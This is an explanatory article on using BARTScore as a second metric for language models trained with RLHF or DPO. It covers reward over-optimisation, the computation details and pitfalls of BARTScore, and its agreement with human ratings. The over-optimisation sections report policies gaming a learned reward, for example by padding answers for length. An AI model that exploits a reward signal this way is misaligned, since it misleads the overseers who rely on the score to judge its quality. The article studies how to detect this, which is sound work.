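# BARTScore as an independent check on language models trained against a reward model

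## Why a model trained against a reward score needs a second measure

BARTScore is an automatic measure of text quality, developed to evaluate summaries, translations and similar output. It rates generated text by the probability that BART, a language model from 2019, assigns to it when given some other text as input, such as the article behind a summary. Papers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, sometimes report BARTScore alongside the score from a reward model, which has learned from human or AI preferences to give a response a single score. They report both because training pushes the reward score up directly, so it is no longer a neutral measure of the result.

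### How preference training works

A pretrained language model can continue any text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT.

The team first trained GPT-3 to reproduce example answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. This supervised fine-tuning produced the SFT model, which later serves as the usual baseline. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response a single score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a labeller would choose.

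The last step uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model is now called the policy, because it chooses an output for each prompt. It answers prompts that carry no human labels at all, about 31,000 of them in this case. The reward model scores each answer, and PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity that PPO maximises is, in its basic form,

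$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the SFT model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm in it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how much each unit of drift costs.

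A policy can also learn from preferences without a separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), few people used this approach until it was revived for fine-tuning language models. The best-known method is DPO (direct preference optimisation), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, describes DPO as refining the policy through a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. DPO replaces the reward with the policy's own probabilities relative to those of the SFT model. DPO training therefore produces no outside reward score, and a paper that reports one has used a separate reward model.

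### Over-optimisation

Suppose that longer answers in the preference data are usually better because they contain more of what the user needed. A reward model trained on those data may come to reward length itself, and training against it then pushes the policy to write longer answers. At first the extra sentences add useful content, but later they are padding. The reward score keeps rising while the quality people care about levels off or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and note in a footnote that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They treat the effect as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

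In an early study with human judges, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model and different penalties for drift. Labellers then compared the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary but made it shorter, the larger reward model gave the edited version a higher score 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

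Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues measured the effect with a stand-in. They declared one large reward model to be the truth (the "gold" model), used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

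$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when they sampled $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, a method known as best-of-$n$. (The $\beta$ here is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the penalty above.) The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level by $d = \alpha/\beta$. Reinforcement learning gave a different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with the same rise and fall. The proxy score, meanwhile, kept climbing roughly in line with $d$.

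The usual defence is to limit how far the policy may diverge from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a fixed divergence budget as the consensus approach and work out how large it should be. In their model, the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the divergence budget, so a budget much above $\log M$ risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much preference data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fit the law closely. They also note that direct methods without a reward model, such as DPO, show the same inverted U.

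A budget of this kind limits the damage but does not show whether any has occurred. The location of the peak depends on the reward model's size and data, and a team running a real training job has no gold model with which to find it. It is also unclear whether the penalty does more than stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

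### Why the training reward is weak evidence

A flat reward curve means that the optimisation failed, and a rising one means that it worked. But the curve would rise both before and after the quality of the model's output peaks.

Even before the peak the score overstates the gain, for a reason that needs no bad behaviour from anyone. Let the reward score be the true quality $X$ plus some independent noise $Z$. Selecting answers with high scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat{x}$ is

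$$\mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]) \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality and noise have equal variances, half of any improvement in the score is noise. Quality still rises with the score in this simple case, so noise alone cannot explain the fall in quality that the experiments found. Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to the reward model's failures on outputs unlike those in its training data. One such failure is runaway length.

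A reward model's accuracy before the policy is trained is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the larger reward model picked the same summary as a labeller for 69.7% of pairs from the supervised model of the same size, but for 62.3% of pairs from the policy trained with human feedback. Part of that drop occurred because the second set was harder to judge, since labellers also agreed with one another less often on it (about 60% of the time, down from 71%).

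Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on human judgement, measuring how often labellers preferred a model's output to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. A team that cannot afford labellers might use an automatic substitute. Options include a held-out reward model, which played no part in training; an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to rate or compare outputs; and a text metric such as BARTScore.

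### What BART contributes

Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, trained their model to repair damaged text. They masked 30% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in each document, replaced each run of masked tokens with a single blank, and shuffled the sentences. BART's encoder takes in the damaged version, and its decoder produces the original text one token at a time. Training raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct tokens. The model was trained on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text, without any human preferences between answers.

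Because the decoder works token by token, it can also score a text that someone else wrote. At each position, it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and the sum of their logarithms is the text's log-probability. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.0125 and a log-probability of about −4.4. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values nearer to zero mean more probable text. BARTScore is essentially the log-probability divided by the number of tokens in the text.

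BART may be less suited to scoring chatbot answers than summaries. In the original BART experiments, a plain left-to-right language model predicted the human answers in ELI5, a dataset of long answers to open questions, better than BART did. Lewis and colleagues suggest that BART is less effective when the input only loosely constrains the output, and a request for ideas constrains the reply far less than a news article constrains its summary.

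### Three senses of independence

Papers that report a second metric tend to call it independent, and the word can mean at least three things.

Calling a metric independent can mean that it was not the training signal. A careful description of the setup can settle this if it covers every point where a score can influence the result. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model partly by its reward-model score on validation prompts, so the reward model influenced even the baseline, which was never trained against it. Similarly, a team that picks its best checkpoint by BARTScore has used BARTScore as a mild training signal.

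Independence can mean that the metric did not learn from the same preference data. A held-out reward model often fails to meet this condition. If it learned from the comparisons that trained the first reward model, it may have picked up the same labellers' habits. BART meets the condition because its pretraining used no preference data. However, some forms of BARTScore compare the generated text with a reference, a text taken as a good answer. If that reference is the winning response from the preference dataset, the score depends on the preference data after all. Readers can check for this too in a description of the setup.

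Independence here mainly means that the metric does not share the reward model's errors. If both score confident, well-formed nonsense highly, both scores will rise as the policy learns to produce it, and their agreement will look like evidence that the policy has improved. Training the two models differently makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out. BART and the GPT-3 family were both trained on large amounts of web text, so they could easily both overrate fluent prose.

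Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rates suggest how much reward models' errors can overlap. On pairs of summaries from their trained policy, a smaller and a larger reward model agreed with labellers 57% and 62% of the time. If their disagreements with the labellers were unrelated, the two models should have agreed with each other on about 52% of pairs, but they agreed on 71%. Some of the excess comes from noise in the human labels, which can make two good models appear wrong on the same pairs. A rough correction that treats every label as equally noisy raises the expected figure to about 59%, still well below 71%. Both reward models were trained on the same project's comparison data, so they illustrate the risk for a held-out reward model better than the risk for BART. Gao and colleagues list the same concern among their limitations, noting that results from a synthetic gold model might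 not carry over to real settings because reward models may be substantially correlated.

A second measure must also predict human preferences, because even a coin toss makes errors unrelated to a reward model's. On those same pairs, the log-probability that the larger supervised model assigned to a summary matched the larger reward model's choice 45% of the time, so it did not simply repeat that model's judgements, but it matched the labellers' choice only 47% of the time. This is a reason for concern about BARTScore, which is also built on log-probability, but it does not directly predict how BARTScore would perform. BART is a different model, and the drift penalty in training already contains a log-probability under the SFT model, so the measure tested here was partly inside the training signal.

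A metric may share the reward model's errors, so it has to be tested against human judgements of the trained policy's own outputs. The test is whether, in cases where the reward model and the humans disagree, the metric agrees with the reward model more often than its general accuracy would predict.

Most published tests are simpler. They measure how well a metric's scores track human ratings overall, a procedure called meta-evaluation, and report one of three correlation coefficients, each running from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relation. Pearson's measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, so a few extreme values can change it a good deal. Spearman's is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Kendall's is the share of output pairs that the metric and the humans order alike minus the share they order differently.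 Without ties, it converts directly to an agreement rate. The reward model's 62% above corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.25, and the log-probability's 47% to about −0.05.

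## Computing a BARTScore

BARTScore takes two texts. BART's encoder processes one of them, $x$, and its decoder assigns a probability to each token of the other, $y$. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTSCORE*, the paper that introduced the metric, define the score as a weighted sum of log-probabilities:

$$\mathrm{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta)$$

Here $y$ is a text of $m$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$, $\theta$ is the set of BART's parameters, and $\omega_t$ is the weight of the token at position $t$. Unequal weights could make informative words count for more. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring very common words, giving rare words extra weight, and weighting each token by its prior probability. None of these methods beat equal weights, so BARTScore weights every token equally.

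Equal weights can still mean two things. If every weight is 1, the score is a sum, and if every weight is $1/m$, it is an average. The released code, *bart_score.py*, adds up the log-probabilities and divides by the number of tokens in $y$. The README file that accompanies the code, *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021), also describes the result as an average. Later papers follow the code, so in practice the formula is

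$$\mathrm{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta)$$

Suppose $y$ is the three-token text from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, plus a fourth token with a probability of 0.8. The four log-probabilities sum to −4.605 and average −1.151. Converting the average back into a probability gives $e^{-1.151} \approx 0.32$, the typical (geometric mean) token probability.

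A text twice as long with the same pattern of probabilities would have a sum of −9.21 but the same average. As EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out, summed log-probabilities favour shorter texts, so a policy that learned to write longer answers would lose points for length alone. Averaging removes that penalty, but length can still affect the score because padding can be easy to predict.

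### A worked example from a real translation

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*, print the log-probability of each token in a faulty translation and then correct the errors step by step. The reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday." The translation has "Jerry" instead of "Mike", adds "happily", omits "my" and gives the day as Friday. It scores −3.81, and the token "Jerry" has a log-probability of −15.90. Replacing "Jerry" with "Mike" raises the score to −2.85, deleting "happily" raises it to −1.89, and inserting "my" and changing the day to Thursday raises it to −1.24.

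Omitting "my" lowers the score of the next word, "friend", because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The log-probability of "friend" is −4.78 before the correction and −0.10 after it. A low probability does not always indicate an error. The correct name "Mike" still has a log-probability of −4.44, lower than the −2.67 for "went", which is in the wrong tense.

The ten visible tokens of the final sentence sum to −14.83, which would average −1.48, but the reported score of −1.24 matches division by 12. BART's tokeniser adds a marker at the start and end of every text, and the code counts both. BART evidently gave these markers probabilities close to 1, so they added almost nothing to the sum but increased the divisor. If the same held in the four-token example above, the code would return about −0.77 instead of −1.15. The effect is large for one-line replies and negligible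 for answers of several hundred tokens.

Correcting "Jerry" to "Mike" raised this short sentence's score by almost a whole point, but in a 300-token answer the same correction would raise the average by about 0.04. A wrong name or date can therefore have little effect on the score of a typical chatbot answer.

### Scoring directions

The scoring direction is the choice of which text BART is given and which it must predict. Yuan and colleagues describe four uses of BARTScore, which involve the source (the input, such as an article or a user's request), the hypothesis (the generated text being scored) and the reference.

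| Use | Encoder processes | Decoder predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | source | hypothesis |
| Precision | reference | hypothesis |
| Recall | hypothesis | reference |
| F score | average of precision and recall | |

Faithfulness needs no reference, which makes it attractive for open-ended requests. BART tends to assign low probability to statements with no basis in the source and to ungrammatical sentences, so Yuan and colleagues also use this direction to measure fluency and coherence. It cannot detect omissions, so a summary that covers only one of an article's five main points can score well if the source supports every word. It is also harder to apply to chat, because a request seldom contains its own answer. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, nothing in the request supports "Canberra" over "Sydney", and BART can distinguish them only by what it learned in pretraining.

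Precision replaces the source with a reference. Claims that contradict the reference should lower the score, but correct claims that the reference leaves out can lower it too. This puts a good answer at a disadvantage if it takes a different approach from the reference. Precision also misses omissions, for the same reason faithfulness does.

Recall detects omissions because BART has to predict the whole reference from the hypothesis. If the hypothesis leaves out a point, the tokens that express that point in the reference become harder to predict. But BART never assigns a probability to the hypothesis, so adding a false paragraph to a complete answer may barely lower the score, and clumsy wording may not lower it at all if the content is clear. A practical advantage of recall is that the sum and the average rank the hypotheses for a given prompt identically, because the reference is the same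 for all of them.

The F score is the arithmetic mean of precision and recall. A single low value doesn't pull it down as sharply as it does the F1 score used in information retrieval, which is a harmonic mean. An answer with a precision of −1 and a recall of −3 gets the same F score as one with −2 on both, although the first is probably accurate but incomplete. A paper that reports an F score should also report precision and recall.

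Yuan and colleagues chose the direction to suit the task. They used recall where annotators had measured how much of the reference's content a summary covered, faithfulness for factual accuracy and linguistic quality, and the F score for translation and for turning structured data into sentences. They did not test answers to general instructions, so a team evaluating a chatbot has no established choice. It should pick a direction before looking at the results, so that it cannot select whichever of the four gives the most favourable score.

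The direction is easy to get wrong in code. *add metrics*, a change to the evaluation code for the long-text benchmark SCROLLS, calculated "precision" by predicting the reference from the hypothesis and "recall" by predicting the hypothesis from the reference. *Update metrics/bart_score.py* calculates both in the correct direction. The swap doesn't change the F score, so anyone who looked only at F would have missed it.

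When a prompt has several references, a team must also decide how to combine their scores. The released code can return either the mean or the best score across references, and adding references can raise the best score but never lower it. AutoRAG's *BARTScore*, the documentation for a tool that evaluates systems answering from retrieved documents, describes computing the F score by averaging the best precision and the best recall, which may come from different references. If one reference gives a precision of −1 and a recall of −3, and another gives −3 and −1, this method produces an F score of −1, although either reference alone would give −2.

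### Checkpoints

Yuan and colleagues use three BART checkpoints (saved sets of model parameters), which differ in what the model learned to produce from its input.

Plain BART (bart-large) has learned only to restore damaged text, so when it is given an intact article, its training favors reproducing the article over summarizing it. The second checkpoint, bart-large-cnn, was trained further on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles and short summaries. To produce the third, Yuan and colleagues trained bart-large-cnn on 30,000 random examples from ParaBank2, a large collection of paraphrases. One pass through the examples, with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, took less than an hour on two consumer graphics cards. Fine-tuning generally improved agreement with human ratings, though training on paraphrases reduced it for factual accuracy.

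None of the three was trained to answer requests. Scoring replies to questions is far from the summarization task bart-large-cnn learned, so the model may assign a higher probability to a reply that restates the question than to a direct answer. The README also explains how to fine-tune a custom version. A team could fine-tune BART on good chatbot answers, but if it took them from its preference dataset, the metric would no longer be independent. Taking references from that dataset would cause the same problem.

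The same two sentences get different scores from different checkpoints. In the *BARTScore* README, the score for predicting "This is fun." from "This is interesting." is −2.51 with bart-large-cnn and −2.34 with the ParaBank2 version.

Papers do not always make clear which checkpoint they used. Yuan and colleagues use "vanilla" for plain BART, whereas Lu and colleagues use "vanilla BARTScore" for any version without their own error analysis, and they vary the checkpoint by task. *bart_score.py* defaults to bart-large-cnn, which is neither paper's definition of vanilla. For the ParaBank2 version, the code first loads bart-large-cnn and then replaces its parameters from a separate file, so a configuration that lists only the checkpoint's name looks the same for both versions.

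### Prompts

Yuan and colleagues also tried adding short phrases, called prompts, to the text to bring the task closer to what BART had learned. These prompts are unrelated to the requests that users send to a chatbot. For example, the phrase "in other words" between a reference and a hypothesis suggests that a restatement will follow. The phrase can go at the end of the encoder's text or at the start of the text that the decoder predicts.

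For prompts, the team started from "in summary" for the faithfulness direction and "in other words" for directions that use a reference. They gathered alternatives from a synonym website, for a total of 70 phrases for faithfulness, including "to cut a long story short", and 34 for the others. An automated search over a much larger space had produced worse prompts. For summaries and for sentences written from structured data, they scored each hypothesis with every phrase in the set for that direction and averaged the results, so one faithfulness score took 70 runs of the model. For translation they used a single phrase, "such as", chosen using an earlier year's data. Prompts mostly helped the score track overlap in content and seldom helped with factual accuracy.

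When the phrase goes at the start of the predicted text, the formula in the paper's appendix includes the phrase's tokens in both the sum and the divisor. For example, suppose a three-token phrase has a total log-probability of −9 and the text after it averages −1.151 per token. The score is −1.94 if that text has four tokens and −1.28 if it has 40, because the phrase's −9 is averaged over more tokens. An improbable phrase therefore gives longer hypotheses a small advantage, which is undesirable in a check on a policy that may have learned to write at length. Putting the phrase at the end of the encoder's text avoids this, since BART does not have to predict it.

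### The input length limit

BART can process at most 1,024 tokens in its encoder and 1,024 in its decoder. Start and end markers take up two tokens in each, leaving room for very roughly 750 English words. *bart_score.py* cuts both texts at this limit without warning. Raising the limit would not help, because BART has learned positions only up to that length.

The scoring direction determines which text truncation cuts off. For faithfulness and precision, the decoder predicts the hypothesis, so any of it past the token limit has no effect on the score. In a 1,500-token answer, that is almost a third of the text. If the answer starts well but repeats itself or breaks down after the limit, the score covers only the good part. This is a serious gap in a check for over-optimisation, because runaway length is a known symptom.

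For recall, the hypothesis goes into the encoder. Truncating it removes content that could have helped BART predict the reference, so an answer that reaches its conclusion late may appear incomplete. A false or rambling ending does not lower the score if it falls beyond the limit.

When a source is too long, the code keeps the beginning and drops the end. In a long conversation, the end contains the user's latest message, so BART would score a reply to a question missing from its input. Evaluators can avoid this by dropping the oldest messages first, provided that they do the same for every model they compare.

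The token limit also varies between implementations. AutoRAG keeps 1,024 as its default, but LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.bart_score* sets it to 256 with the same bart-large-cnn checkpoint. Two teams using these defaults could get different scores for the same 600-token answers, even when scoring in the same direction.

### Comparing raw scores

A raw BARTScore has no natural threshold for "good". A score of −2 means that BART gave the typical token a probability of about 0.14, but how low that is depends on the text it scored and the input it was given.

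Recall scores depend partly on how predictable the references are. If the references in a test set are full of part numbers and unusual names, BART will assign them low probabilities even when given an excellent answer. The same policy might average −3 on that set and −2 on one with plainer references. A faithfulness score of −1.5 and a recall score of −2.5 are not comparable either, since they measure the predictability of different texts. Swapping BART for another language model also changes the scale, even if both models assign the same total probability to every text, because, as EleutherAI explains, they may split the text into different numbers of tokens. A text with a total log-probability of −12 scores −3 if it has four tokens and −2 if it has six.

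Raw BARTScores are comparable only when the checkpoint, direction, references, prompts and length limit are the same. For an alignment paper, the useful quantity is the difference in score between the policy and the SFT model on the same user requests. Comparing the policy's score with one from another paper usually shows little.

### Rescaling by the reference's own score

Negative numbers with no lower limit are awkward to present, so some papers rescale them. Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer chip designers' questions. They used the ParaBank2 checkpoint, averaged over four prompts including "In other words", and divided the score of the reference given itself by the score of interest:

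$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\mathrm{BARTScore}(\mathrm{ref} \to \mathrm{ref})}{\mathrm{BARTScore}(\mathrm{ref} \to \mathrm{hyp})} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\mathrm{BARTScore}(\mathrm{ref} \to \mathrm{ref})}{\mathrm{BARTScore}(\mathrm{hyp} \to \mathrm{ref})}$$

BART can usually predict a text more easily from an exact copy than from anything else. Recall is the reference's score given itself divided by its score given the hypothesis, so scores of −0.5 and −1.5 give a recall of 0.33. On 100 questions from engineers, the original Llama model had an F score of 34.73%, and the best fine-tuned version had 44.59%. Very roughly, the original model's scores were 2.9 times as negative as the reference's score given itself, and the fine-tuned version's were 2.2 times as negative.

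Shi and colleagues state that the result lies between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values above 1. Precision compares how predictable two different texts are, and a short, conventional hypothesis can be easier to predict from a technical reference than the reference is from its own copy. A hypothesis that scores −0.6 against a reference with a self-score of −0.9 would have a precision of 1.5. Shi and colleagues took the ratio from the SCROLLS code. The version Elad deleted from that project in *remove unused metrics* applied the ratio only to recall, where both scores refer to the same text.

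For a single reference, the ratio keeps hypotheses in the same order as the raw score. Averages over several prompts can reverse it, as in this invented example with two models and two references:

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference given itself | −0.1 | −1.0 | |
| Model A, raw recall | −0.5 | −3.0 | −1.75 |
| Model B, raw recall | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.00 |
| Model A, ratio | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
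| Model B, ratio | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Model A scores higher on raw scores, but Model B scores higher on ratios. The ratio shrinks differences among poor scores and enlarges them among good ones. Each reference's self-score determines how much that reference can contribute.

The deleted SCROLLS code also calculated the raw score minus the self-score. This difference is better for comparing two models, because the self-score cancels out and leaves the gap between their raw scores unchanged. Raising $e$ to the power of the difference gives a number that is easier to read. In the earlier example, $e^{-1.5-(-0.5)} \approx 0.37$, so the typical reference token was 37% as probable given the hypothesis as given the reference itself. However, averaging this number can also reverse the order of two models, as can averaging scores after a sigmoid function has mapped them to the range from 0 to 1.

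A result from Shi and colleagues shows why a paper should print raw scores next to rescaled ones. They removed the relevant documents from 100 questions and trained two versions of the model to admit when they lacked information. The version with more of this training gave an answer like "I don't know" 70 times, yet its BARTScore recall is listed as 26.23%, above the original model's 20.73%. Its recall on BERTScore, a metric that compares vector representations of words, fell as expected, and they write that recall fell for both versions. The 26.23% may be a misprint, but readers can't tell without the raw scores.

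### Settings to report

To reproduce a BARTScore, another team needs the outputs themselves and the following details:

- The exact checkpoint, including whether the ParaBank2 parameters or any custom fine-tuning replaced the standard ones.
- The scoring direction, described by which text went into the encoder and which the decoder predicted. "Precision" alone is not enough, given the swapped labels in the SCROLLS code. An F score needs both of its components.
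- What counted as the source. For a conversation, this means stating whether it included earlier messages, system instructions and the labels that mark each speaker.
- Who or what wrote the references, how many there were per prompt, and whether the score is the mean or the best across them.
- The wording and position of any added phrases, and how the team combined their scores.
- Whether the score is a sum or a per-token average, and which version of which code produced it, since this settles whether markers and added phrases count.
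- The length limit, which end of the text was cut, and the share of texts affected, separately for the policy and the SFT model. If the policy writes longer answers, it will lose more text.
- Any rescaling, whether it came before or after averaging over prompts, and the raw scores.

A paper can report most of these settings in two sentences. For example, it might say that it used bart-large-cnn without ParaBank2 parameters or added phrases, with one human-written reference in the encoder and the answer in the decoder. The second sentence might say that the scores are per-token averages from *bart_score.py*, with a 1,024-token limit that truncated 2% of the SFT model's answers and 11% of the policy's.

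## Agreement with human judgement on summaries and translations

Most of the evidence that BARTScore tracks human ratings comes from the meta-evaluation that Yuan and colleagues published with the metric in 2021. It covers 16 datasets and seven aspects of quality: informativeness, relevance, fluency, coherence, factual accuracy, coverage of the reference's content, and adequacy (whether a translation keeps the original's meaning). BARTScore beat the best existing metrics in 16 of the 22 tests.

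BARTScore's 16 wins are less impressive than they sound, because seven of the 16 datasets are language pairs from a single translation competition. Each test also included several versions of BARTScore, and a win by any of them counted. In the published results, 14 of the 16 wins came outside translation: all three tests of factual accuracy, all three on turning structured data into sentences, and eight of the nine on summary quality.

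Besides BERTScore, the metrics compared with BARTScore included ROUGE and BLEU, which count words and phrases that the hypothesis shares with a reference. PRISM uses the probability of a text under a paraphrasing model, and QAGS checks facts using questions about both texts. COMET and BLEURT were trained on human ratings.

| Test | Plain BART | bart-large-cnn | ParaBank2 version | With added phrases | Best rival |
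|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, mean Kendall | 0.281 | 0.317 | 0.331 | 0.337 | COMET, 0.339 |
| Summaries, mean Spearman | 0.465 | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.518 | PRISM, 0.410 |
| Factual accuracy, Rank19, share correct | 0.684 | 0.836 | 0.788 | 0.796 | PRISM, 0.780 |
| Factual accuracy, QAGS-CNN, Pearson | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.719 | BERTScore, 0.576 |
| Factual accuracy, QAGS-XSUM, Pearson | 0.009 | 0.184 | 0.074 | 0.094 | QAGS, 0.175 |
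| Data to text, mean Spearman | 0.190 | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.270 | PRISM, 0.219 |

### Translation

The translation data came from WMT19, a 2019 competition, and covered translations into English from seven languages. The best version of BARTScore had a Kendall coefficient of 0.337, which means that, ignoring ties, it put 67% of translation pairs in the same order as the human judges. The figure was 64% for plain BARTScore and 60% for BLEU. COMET did no better than the best version of BARTScore, although only COMET was trained on human ratings.

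Most of the improvement over plain BART came from fine-tuning. The paraphrase training suits this task well because a good translation and its reference have the same meaning in different words. Plain BART learned to restore a text's original wording, so it probably scores legitimate rewordings too low. Training on the ParaBank2 paraphrases should correct some of that.

Adding the phrase "such as" raised the average coefficient by only 0.006, and German accounted for about four-fifths of the gain. The German coefficient rose from 0.205 to 0.238, significantly above COMET's 0.219. The coefficients for the other six languages changed by between −0.002 and +0.005, so there is little reason to expect the phrase to help on new data.

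Yuan and colleagues also tried two other pretrained models, T5 and PEGASUS, in place of BART. Before fine-tuning, the base version of T5 did better than BART on six of the seven languages. After both were fine-tuned on news summaries, BART did better on all seven. The training task seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

### Summaries

The average for summaries combines nine tests from three datasets. REALSumm measures how much of a reference's content a summary covers. SummEval has ratings of coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance for summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. NEWSROOM has similar ratings for 60 articles, each summarised by seven methods. Across the nine tests, BERTScore averaged 0.217 and plain BARTScore averaged 0.465.

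Nearly all of that lead comes from NEWSROOM. On the four NEWSROOM tests, plain BARTScore averaged 0.650 and BERTScore 0.153. On the other five tests, the averages were 0.317 and 0.268. Yuan and colleagues note that the seven NEWSROOM methods differ obviously in quality, so a high correlation there is weak evidence of how a metric would do on harder comparisons. On REALSumm, the simplest form of ROUGE, which counts shared words, scored 0.498 and beat every version of BARTScore.

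The best average, 0.518, also depended on human ratings that a team would not normally have. Yuan and colleagues used them to find the checkpoint that performed best on each dataset, then added the phrases to that checkpoint. The 0.499 for bart-large-cnn is a fairer guide to what a single checkpoint chosen in advance can achieve.

Even that figure may be hard to match on other kinds of text, because SummEval's articles come from the same collection that bart-large-cnn was trained on. The fine-tuning raised the correlation for coherence on SummEval from 0.322 to 0.448, but lowered the average correlation on NEWSROOM from 0.650 to 0.619. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it didn't help on NEWSROOM because the methods there are easy to tell apart and plain BART already did well. The result is also consistent with part of the SummEval gain coming from training on similar articles, a benefit that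 a team scoring chatbot answers would not get.

### Factual accuracy

In Rank19, each of 373 items pairs a source sentence with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. BARTScore with bart-large-cnn gave the correct sentence the higher score 83.6% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 83.9%. This suggests that BART's probabilities can separate a true sentence from a false one when both come from the same short source. The test never compares scores across sources, so it doesn't show that a team could flag false statements by setting a threshold.

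The QAGS data are closer to that problem because they contain human ratings of factual accuracy for summaries of different articles. For 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, the Pearson correlation between the score and these ratings was 0.735. For 239 summaries from XSUM, another news dataset, it was 0.184, so the score accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings.

BARTScore's correlation with human judgement may have fallen on XSUM because those summaries came from a BART model fine-tuned on that dataset, whereas a different system wrote the CNN/DailyMail ones. When a BART model writes a false statement, it has usually given that statement a fairly high probability, and another BART model may well do the same. This possibility matters for anyone using BARTScore as an independent check. Shared errors cannot be the whole explanation, because BERTScore's correlation also fell,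 from 0.576 to 0.024. The XSUM summaries seem to be difficult for every metric.

Paraphrase training lowered the results on all three of these tests. A summary leaves out most of its article, so a model trained to restate everything in its input will tend to assign low probability to any short summary, which can make true and false ones harder to tell apart. However, the same training slightly raised the correlation with factual consistency on SummEval, from 0.382 to 0.401.

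Adding phrases such as "in other words" or "in short" helped BARTScore measure content overlap but seldom factual accuracy, and the effect on fluency and coherence was unpredictable. Yuan and colleagues did not test why. A plausible explanation is that these phrases make any restatement of the input more probable, which helps the score reflect how much content two texts share. They don't indicate whether a meeting took place on Thursday or Friday, and a factual error is often a single wrong word of this kind.

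The results favour the ParaBank2 checkpoint for comparing an answer with a reference that should have the same meaning, and bart-large-cnn for checking a summary against its source. Added phrases are worth trying where content overlap is the main concern. They also improved the data-to-text results, but the average there was still only 0.270.

### The same idea with larger models

If a text's probability under BART is informative, its probability under a larger model might be more so. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, tested this with 19 models of 80 million to 175 billion parameters. (Pengfei Liu is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully separate test of BARTScore.) They define the score as

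$$\mathrm{GPTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, T(d,a,S), \theta)$$

This has the same form as BARTScore, with $h$ for the hypothesis and equal weights. The new part is $T(d,a,S)$, a written instruction that combines a description of the task $d$, a definition of the aspect $a$ and the source or reference $S$. For example, the instruction for fluency is to write "a fluent and grammatical summary" of the article, and the model scores the summary as a response to that instruction.

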